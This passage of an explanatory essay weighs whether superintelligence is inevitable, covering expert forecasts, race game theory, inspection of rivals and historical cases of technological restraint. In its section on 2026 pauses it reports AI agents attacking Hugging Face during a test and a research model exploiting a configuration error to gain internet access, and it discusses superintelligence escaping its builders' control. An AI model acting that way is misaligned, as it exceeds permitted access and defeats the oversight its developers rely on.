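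Comparing surveys makes the dates look even less reliable. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a slightly earlier date (2047) than the 2026 panel (2050), even though their question set a higher bar than the panel's definition of AGI, covering every task, including physical ones. The two groups were different people answering under different assumptions, so their answers don't strictly contradict each other, but the difference between the dates is a poor basis for policy.

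### Assuming that science continues

Respondents to the 2023 survey were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. This is sensible, since AI researchers know more about AI than about wars or treaties, but it means that their answers cannot show that superintelligence is unpreventable. A researcher who says "50 per cent by 2047" is estimating what happens if work goes on, not how likely it is to go on or what would happen if governments restrained it.

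The assumption also leaves unclear whether an international ban on training the largest AI models would count as a major disruption to science. Some respondents might think it would, and set the possibility aside. Others might reason that physics and biology would carry on as usual, and lower their estimates to allow for a ban. The published median combines answers based on either reading.

The 2026 panel's forecast has no such condition, so its 80 per cent should already allow for bans, wars and everything else. The remaining 20 per cent covers the possibilities that AGI proves too hard, that it is too expensive to qualify, and that people stop it, but readers can't tell from the figure how likely each one is.

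Asking forecasters about restraint directly works better. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports on a Swift Centre panel that considered AI at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The panel gave a 19 per cent chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or required by law, will delay such AI by a year or more. Oscar estimates that allowing for this moves the median arrival date back by seven to nine months. These are still forecasts of what people will do, and people may be able to slow AI down even if forecasters think they probably won't.

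Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They may not expect a slowdown, but it would be a mistake to treat AI researchers' forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive as endorsements of the development that would produce it.

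### What individual researchers predict

Individual forecasts are usually much earlier, and their definitions vary even more. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to the news site Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that in an earlier interview Legg expected "full AGI" three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. Superintelligence is further along the same scale. If Legg still expects the same gap, his forecast implies full AGI in the early 2030s, but no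 particular date for superintelligence.

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He uses a more demanding definition of AGI than Legg does, requiring human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. One test he has proposed, which few humans would pass, is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity. Although his date sounds slightly later than Legg's, he is probably the more bullish of the two when measured against the same standard.

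Several other recent forecasts are about AI beyond AGI:

- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, explains. In an essay earlier that month, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the forecast for 2030 was AI that matches the best experts in every field, which is a little below superintelligence as defined here.
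- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks AI may be only three to four years from surpassing top experts at all cognitive work that people can do on a computer. The forecast appears in 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", meaning recursive self-improvement).
- Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 per cent. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also gives Erdil's median date for full automation, which is 2040.
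- Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance within a year of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

Erdil's two figures are consistent. Someone can think a sudden explosion is unlikely in the next two years and still expect machines to take over all human work, including physical work, by 2040.

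Christiano's forecast is the most alarming of these, but it explicitly assumes that AI development continues on its current trajectory without slowing down. Christiano wants the companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. So even a forecaster with one of the shortest timelines does not treat superintelligence as inevitable.

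### Extending a trend line

Some forecasters try to avoid relying on opinion by extending a measured trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a convenient measure for this. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

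The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch data insight from September 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That was five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the trend rate. If scores kept rising by 14 points a year from there, the best would be 202 in November 2028 and 230 in November 2030.

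Nobody knows whether a score of 230 would count as superintelligence, because the scale has no threshold for it. The size of a point depends on how models perform relative to one another on the benchmarks, and no benchmark in the index has a score from 30,000 experts who worked together for ten years. A single number also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. A model could gain 50 points from mathematics and programming alone, and the index cannot show that a model lacks a skill if no benchmark tests it.

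Leading benchmarks also saturate, often within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. The best models then get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch then needs harder tests to continue the scale, and people must be able to write and mark them.

The choice of starting year matters too. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. The writer Benjamin Todd forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, which he admits was too slow in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The index is good evidence that AI is improving quickly, and extending it a year or two seems reasonable. But using it to predict a date for superintelligence also requires guessing where on the scale superintelligence lies.

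### Errors in both directions

In October 2026, Todd reviewed about 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

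The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in a successor to its 2023 survey. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the estimate. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. The expert panel did better, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd had given it 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

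People have also badly overestimated how fast AI would progress. AI Forecast Ledger, a small independent site, tracks the most attention-grabbing public predictions about AI in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September, five of them had come due, and four were wrong, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and a site that collects attention-grabbing predictions will find a lot of exaggeration.

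These records are less contradictory than they look because the errors were mostly about different things. The forecasts that were too slow were mostly about test scores, mathematics and company revenue, while three of the Ledger's four misses were about what AI would do in workplaces. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Superintelligence is defined by ability, so the forecasts that were too slow are more relevant to it. However, a system that excels on tests but disappoints at work may lack some of the abilities that superintelligence requires.

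Accuracy on near-term questions also doesn't show who is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that, in one set of forecasts about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The two groups mostly agreed about the next year's benchmark results but disagreed about what would follow from them.

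Forecasters often revise their estimates, in both directions. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the estimated date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates that AI will take three to five years longer to fully automate coding than the group's earlier model predicted. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, moved their dates earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. Patel had thought early in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

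If an expert's revisions keep going in the same direction, the expert should have moved further the first time. The recent run of revisions towards earlier dates is therefore some reason to think that the surveys' dates are still too late, particularly as the 2026 panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. One reason for doubt is historical research, cited by Sarma and colleagues and based on limited data, which found that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The 2023 survey and the 2026 panel each gave a date 24 years away.

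Survey results also depend on who is asked and who responds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* checked the 2023 survey for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias from differences in seniority or country less likely, but it doesn't show what the people who never replied think. People who choose a career in AI may also be unusually optimistic about it.

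The problem is worse for individual forecasts. Legg and Hassabis work for a company that is trying to build AGI. The forecasts by Patel, Schulman, Erdil, Kokotajlo and Christiano all come from Patel's podcast, which is not a random sample of the field. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) made a more deliberate attempt at variety by interviewing researchers at leading laboratories and others who had published on AI that improves itself. The interviewees disagreed about the timing and about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

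Fisher and Severini doubt that technical expertise can settle how likely superintelligence is or how soon it might arrive. They argue that confident predictions depend on assumptions about how technology develops over long periods, which historians may be as qualified to judge as computer scientists. Their argument seems right for forecasts about 2050 but is less convincing for the next two or three years, because people inside AI companies know things that outsiders don't.

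### How likely is likely enough?

A government can have good reason to prepare for superintelligence without thinking it likely. Suppose some preparation costs $1 billion and would avert $20 billion of damage if superintelligence arrived. It is worth paying for if the probability of superintelligence is above 5 per cent. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Erdil and Kokotajlo put the probability of superintelligence at 20 per cent and over 50 per cent respectively, but both conclude that society needs a plan.

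Planning as if arrival were *certain*, however, means giving up everything that would be useful only if the forecast were wrong. A government that is 90 per cent sure superintelligence will do all scientific research by 2040 might close its university science departments to save money. It would then run a one-in-ten risk of having very few young scientists and needing a generation to train more. The probability needed to justify acting on a forecast depends on the decision. Even 99 per cent might be too low for closing the departments, while 30 per cent could be plenty for a cheap measure that is easy to reverse.

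Whether to restrain AI development depends less on how likely superintelligence is than on how much restraint would change that likelihood, and with what downsides. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the timeline would change under a different diplomatic or investment policy.

Conditional forecasting is still at an early stage. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that whether they can handle conditional ones is still an open problem. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true. If governments restrain AI in 2027, nobody will be able to check when superintelligence would have arrived without those restraints.

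## If one developer or country stopped, would another build it anyway?

If one American AI company stopped, its rivals would almost certainly continue. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers could continue, but they would probably need longer, perhaps years longer, and it is unclear how much their government wants superintelligence. The claim that "someone else will build it anyway" is therefore much stronger for companies than for countries, where a lot depends on what each government believes about the other.

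### The argument from competition

According to the newsletter Obsolete, people inside AI companies reason that AGI is too useful not to build, and that if they don't build it, somebody less responsible will. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a geopolitical version of this argument, saying that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers.

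Vinge made the same argument in the 1993 NASA paper, writing that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Fisher and Severini call this a "competition explosion" and think any account of why people expect a singularity should include it alongside the intelligence explosion.

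*On Technological Determinism* (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, explains how competition between societies could spread a technology. Societies that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger in war tend to conquer or outcompete those that don't, or are imitated by them. A society can refuse such a technology, but after enough rivalry most of the world consists of societies that accepted it, even if nobody wanted that result. Dafoe expects the effect to be strongest over long periods and where competition is intense, so it supports the claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually better than the claim that it will arrive by 2035.

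The argument that another developer would build superintelligence anyway doesn't require anyone to be reckless or mistaken. Every developer could agree that the world would be better off without superintelligence and still build it, because stopping alone would remove that developer's influence without removing the danger. But rivalry is only a reason to build technologies that benefit whoever builds them. If superintelligence would probably escape its builder's control, building it first would bring little advantage.

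### A game with two countries

A simple game shows how much this matters. Two countries each choose whether to build superintelligence or abstain. If both abstain, each gets 3. If one builds alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1, because they have spent heavily and neither is ahead. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

If superintelligence poses no shared danger, two countries deciding whether to build it face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather that neither built it than that both did, but each does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Building gives a country a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. Promises to abstain don't help, since each country would want to break its own.

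If either country builds, there may also be a chance q of disaster, in which case both countries lose 10 instead of getting their usual payoff. Building alone is then worth 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q. Abstaining while the other country abstains is still worth 3, so it is the better choice when q is above 1/14, or about 7 per cent.

But if the other country is already building, abstaining is worth −10q and building is worth 1 − 11q. Building is better by 1 − q, which is positive unless disaster is certain.

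| Choices | No shared danger | 10 per cent chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One builds alone | 4 for the builder, 0 for the other | 2.6 for the builder, −1 for the other |
| Both build | 1 each | −0.1 each |

The game now has two stable outcomes, one where both countries abstain and one where both build, because in either case neither country wants to switch alone. The prisoner's dilemma has become what game theorists call a stag hunt or an assurance game, a problem of trust in which a country will abstain if it expects its rival to abstain.

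A government needs to be fairly sure that its rival will abstain before abstaining is the better bet. If q is the chance of disaster, the probability that the rival abstains must be above (1 − q)/13q. That threshold is 69 per cent when the chance of disaster is 10 per cent and 31 per cent when it is 20 per cent, so a government needs less trust in its rival the more dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. But a government that puts the danger at 5 per cent will build however much it trusts its rival, and a rival that knows this will build as well, even if it is more worried about the danger.

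Two of the assumptions are more doubtful than the rest. The first is that a second builder adds no danger. If a race makes both sides careless and doubles the risk from 10 to 20 per cent, building when the rival builds is worth −1.2 and abstaining is worth −1, so abstaining is best whatever the rival does. The second is that coming second does a country no harm. A government that expects a rival with superintelligence to dominate it might score that outcome at −5 rather than 0. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster from any building, it would then have to be 93 per cent sure that its rival would abstain before it abstained itself.

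Much of the disagreement about racing is over how much the winner would gain and how dangerous the race would be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the danger grows with the gain. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival about to lose would have a strong motive to attack first. A machine able to defeat a great power's armed forces might also be able to escape its developers' control, and whoever did control it would have enough power to threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

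That seems right if both governments accept the premise about control. People who favour racing often accept it too, but draw the opposite conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a healthy lead so that it has room to slow down at the most dangerous moment. On this view, a rival would defect from any agreement as soon as it saw a chance to win, and safety comes from being ahead.

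### How much caution a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this trade-off. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. Teams also differ in enmity, e. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

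Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead in capability by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less safety than s − d, which gives it a victory worth about s − d. If the follower stays behind, the leader's victory is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is the share of the value it loses because its rival won. Overtaking is better for the follower when s is above d/e, so the leader can choose safety of at most d/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

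With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity raises that limit to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40 per cent. A leader can be more cautious if its lead is bigger or its rival minds losing less.

In the model, teams also tend to take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to cut its safety precautions to the exact level needed to win.

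Amodei's view of China resembles the case of total enmity. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian governments, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. But Amodei also hopes that slowing down would give safety research an extra year or two, which is more time than a seven-month lead allows.

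Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) supports coordination with China and export controls on chips, which might widen the lead. It still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this leaves most of the problem unsolved. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This is close to the strategy that follows from the two-country game for a government that is unsure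 of its rival, which is to abstain for a while, watch, and keep the option of building.

Some smaller steps should not frighten either side of this disagreement. One of Amodei's proposals would bar companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future models during the new model's first 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates from its modelling, with high uncertainty, that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. That would use up most, but not all, of a seven-month lead.

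### How few could carry on

Borretti argues that governments could regulate frontier AI because it has so few developers. *On Inevitability* says there are effectively two frontier companies, both in one city, and that each small advance costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the world's two largest economies are in the race, whereas even North Korea has built nuclear weapons. Two is a low count, since Google's best models are usually close behind, but even a generous list of frontier developers would be short.

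Such a short list doesn't make it any more effective for one company to stop alone, however. The companies are at most months apart, use similar methods and hire one another's researchers, as Borretti also points out. If Anthropic closed, much of its staff would probably be working on the same problems at OpenAI or Google within months. A company that stops alone can lose its market without delaying superintelligence much.

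The supply of chips depends on even fewer companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. A few governments acting together could therefore make frontier training much harder for everyone else.

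They may not have this power for long. Reuters reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype of such a machine. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. Controls on chips also give China a strong reason to make its own.

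Suppose American companies would reach superintelligence in four years at today's pace, and Chinese developers are seven months behind. If the Americans stopped and the Chinese kept up their speed, superintelligence would arrive seven months later. But followers usually move faster than leaders, because they can copy methods, train on a leader's outputs and avoid its failed experiments. If losing those advantages and having too few chips halved the Chinese developers' speed, they would need a little over nine years. Somebody else could still build superintelligence in either case, but five extra years is a long time in which to do safety research or negotiate.

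Half speed is a guess, and China might move faster than that. A ban might send American researchers abroad, and China could put more money into chips once it saw a chance to lead. Open-weight models that anyone can already download would also remain available. But the usual argument, that a rival would take the leader's place on the same schedule, leaves out that the follower's current speed depends partly on the leader.

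### What China's leaders want

The competitive argument also assumes that China would try to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). American officials and executives often describe a race with China to superintelligence, but Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that the Chinese state has been racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which he wrote with Stephen Cave, warned that talk of a race could be harmful even if no race existed, by making each side see the other as a threat.

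Chinese policy documents mostly support this reading. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council published in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, health care and government. Its headline target is more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive within five years would probably not make adoption rates its main goal.

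Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the goal beyond AGI. Chinese companies can make progress even if their government doesn't share these ambitions, but they would probably need its help with chips and electricity to overtake American companies.

People who expect China to defect can reply that published plans reveal little about secret ones, and that intentions can change within months. Data centres and engineers that serve hospitals today could later be moved to a crash programme. The most likely trigger for such a change would be an American breakthrough with obvious military uses. These are good reasons not to count on China's present aims lasting, but weaker reasons to assume that it is already racing. They also suggest that American actions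 may affect China's aims.

There is also little sign that China's leaders want to stop. When the heads of American companies called for slower development in September 2026, Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was doing the same. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't commit either side to abstain, but it gives each some evidence about how seriously the other takes the danger, and in the two-country game that belief decides the outcome. *On Inevitability* predicts that both countries will take the danger seriously enough to stop, because if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, and neither country wants to destroy itself. This is plausible if the danger is clear, but as long as experts in both countries disagree about its size, one government may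 put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other at 20.

### When OpenAI paused

In 2026 a leading developer actually did stop, twice, though only partly and only for a short time.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a test. In August, the company found that its next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the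 pace of development between laboratories and between countries.

Anthropic did not publicly follow. A few days earlier, it had said that its most capable models would need no pause if it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report, as Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This seemed to support the argument that if one developer stops, another will continue. But at the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Its public statements in August had given the impression that it was racing ahead.

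Each company was responding to its own accidents and does not seem to have stopped because the other did. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. Siegler admitted that the analogy was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. Without one, nobody can enforce a slowdown, and a company that slows down has to hope that the others will too.

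By September the companies were at least discussing an agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. But Siddiqui (2026) warned in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that consensus could be difficult. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea.

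Endorsing a slowdown takes little effort, and the leading developer gives up the least by doing so. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their statements would otherwise look like a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

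OpenAI began its second pause eight days after those endorsements, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Outsiders mostly cannot tell what OpenAI's rivals did in those eleven days, because AI companies do not publish their training schedules. None is publicly known to have paused alongside OpenAI or to have sped up to exploit the gap. A lawsuit gave them a reason to avoid any appearance of coordination. On 21 September, the day after the pause began, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust claim that the four companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down, possibly harming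 paying subscribers. Amodei had already conceded that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is therefore one obstacle to restraint among companies that governments could change.

OpenAI's eleven-day pause was too short to be a good test of whether rivals would take over. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, eleven days of progress is worth less than half a point. No rival could have changed its plans in time to benefit much, and OpenAI could expect to make up the loss. The AI Futures Project's modelling (Lifland) suggests that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The pause does show that a leading company can stop for a week or two without losing its position, but no company has tested whether it could stop for a year.

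OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks despite commercial pressure. *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) ("Slamming on the brakes"), by the Chinese business reporter 刘晓洁, reports that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and that OpenAI's investors were disappointed. A harder problem, which the article also raises, is that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI paused for safety or because a training run had gone badly.

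### Checking that a rival has stopped

Trust is easier when each side can check on the other. For companies, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each developer, with access much like an employee's. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators place supervisors inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with such evaluators. Embedded evaluators could have established why OpenAI paused in August, or whether Anthropic was pausing too.

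If governments agreed to stop, inspectors would probably start by monitoring chips and electricity. The largest training runs need enormous numbers of advanced chips, in buildings that use as much power as a city and are easy to see from space. Few factories make these chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave and check later that they are where their owners say they are. Inspectors would find it harder to verify what the chips are doing. A data centre that serves customers by day could secretly train a model at night, unless inspectors can examine its records or the chips report their activity. Small teams looking for better algorithms would be even harder to find.

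Imperfect inspections can still help. A government might start out thinking its rival is equally likely to be abstaining or running a secret project. If inspectors would have a 50 per cent chance each year of finding such a project, three years without a discovery should make the government about 89 per cent confident that its rival is abstaining. That is well above the 69 per cent it needs in the two-country game with a 10 per cent danger, but below the 93 per cent it needs if it also dreads coming second. Three years may also be too slow if a secret project could finish in two.

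In the race model, teams tend to take more risks when they have better information about capabilities, so inspectors would ideally confirm that a rival is keeping to the limits without revealing how close it is to superintelligence. Nuclear inspectors similarly try to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design.

A ban would become harder to enforce over time. If computing costs keep falling at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, hundreds of organisations could eventually afford a training run that only the largest companies can pay for today, and they could do it in buildings that satellites would not identify. A ban that also limited research into cheaper training would slow the fall in costs, but inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as data centres.

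## Have societies declined to build technologies they could have built?

Yes, several times, though mostly where the technology promised little profit or little military advantage, and some of the restraint did not last. For example, nobody is known to have cloned a human being, nearly thirty years after people began calling it inevitable. Obsolete quotes Sam Altman as telling the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Altman's claim is wrong as a general rule, but superintelligence would be far more profitable than human cloning and far more useful in war, so the details of each case matter.

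### Looking for technologies that nobody built

People who fear that somebody will build a catastrophic machine often want to build a safe one first. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that they should at least consider stopping anyone from building the dangerous one. Grace works at AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or risks to other people. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then study the promising ones.

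AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated. The group values geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet scientists and environmental groups have held back even the experiments needed to test it. Some countries gave up nuclear power that would have provided billions of dollars in value and saved at least a thousand lives a year. Drug companies declined to test covid vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, and the group estimates that this decision led to 100,000 or more deaths.

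These sums are huge, but it is unclear who would have received them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A drug company could not have charged for most of the lives it saved by finishing a month early, whereas AI companies already charge for their models.

In *AI Governance at CSER*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, many of which still need proper study. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include weather weapons, radioactive "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

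Maas thinks even this list is probably an undercount. People remember the weapons that countries built better than the ones they rejected, which are recorded only in footnotes, if at all. Historians may also assume afterwards that a rejected technology would never have worked. *Technologies in Decline* describes a similar problem in the study of technology, an "innovation bias" in which researchers study how technologies rise and neglect how they fall.

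Someone searching for restraint can also mistake an ordinary failure for it, which creates a bias in the other direction. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries surely contributed. Teller's bomb had no obvious military use. Other entries on such lists are only delays. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes American home genetic tests, which were held back from 2013 to 2017. A few well-documented cases are therefore more informative than the length of any list.

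### Cloned and edited children

In 1996 researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly. President Clinton soon halted federal funding for research on human cloning, and governments across the world took similar steps. Many people expected these restrictions to fail. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls that the physicist Richard Seed declared in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will", and that a 2001 *Wired* cover predicted a human clone within twelve months. A company linked to a UFO religion announced the birth of a human clone in 2002 but never produced evidence.

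The restraint has lasted for almost three decades, and nobody is confirmed to have broken it. Laws helped, but so did the ordinary rules of academic life. Karpf points out that a secret university team would have had to lie to its ethics board, and every member would have risked their career. Dolly took 277 attempts, and a similar failure rate in people would have meant many miscarriages and probably some very sick babies. More broadly, Karpf argues that difficult science needs laboratories, money and a community of researchers who check each other's work, so a lone genius can't easily carry on after governments withdraw support.

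Demand for human cloning was also weak. A few grieving parents and rich eccentrics wanted clones, but most people who want children can have them in other ways, and no army needed clones. Human cloning shows that societies can keep declining to build a technology when demand for it is modest.

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants inherit, is a harder test because it could prevent disease. CRISPR, the tool that made it practical, dates from 2012. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, became alarmed when scientists used it to produce edited monkeys. The Berggruen Institute's *The humility of bioscientists* reports that she wondered whether people would do the same with human embryos and concluded that they would.

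Informal restraint on starting pregnancies with edited embryos lasted about six years after the invention of CRISPR. The first person known to break it was the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos edited to resist HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. At least seventy countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

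Most couples have less reason to edit embryos than it might seem, because clinics can already screen embryos for serious inherited diseases and implant a healthy one. But in 2025 several American start-ups began working openly towards edited babies. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million and said it would first study whether editing could be made safe. Three gene-therapy organisations responded to the renewed interest that year by calling for a ten-year moratorium. Private money can replace some of the public money that governments withhold, and a company can move to a country with looser laws. The norm against edited babies has survived one violation, but it may not last if editing becomes a profitable industry.

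### A weapons treaty without inspectors

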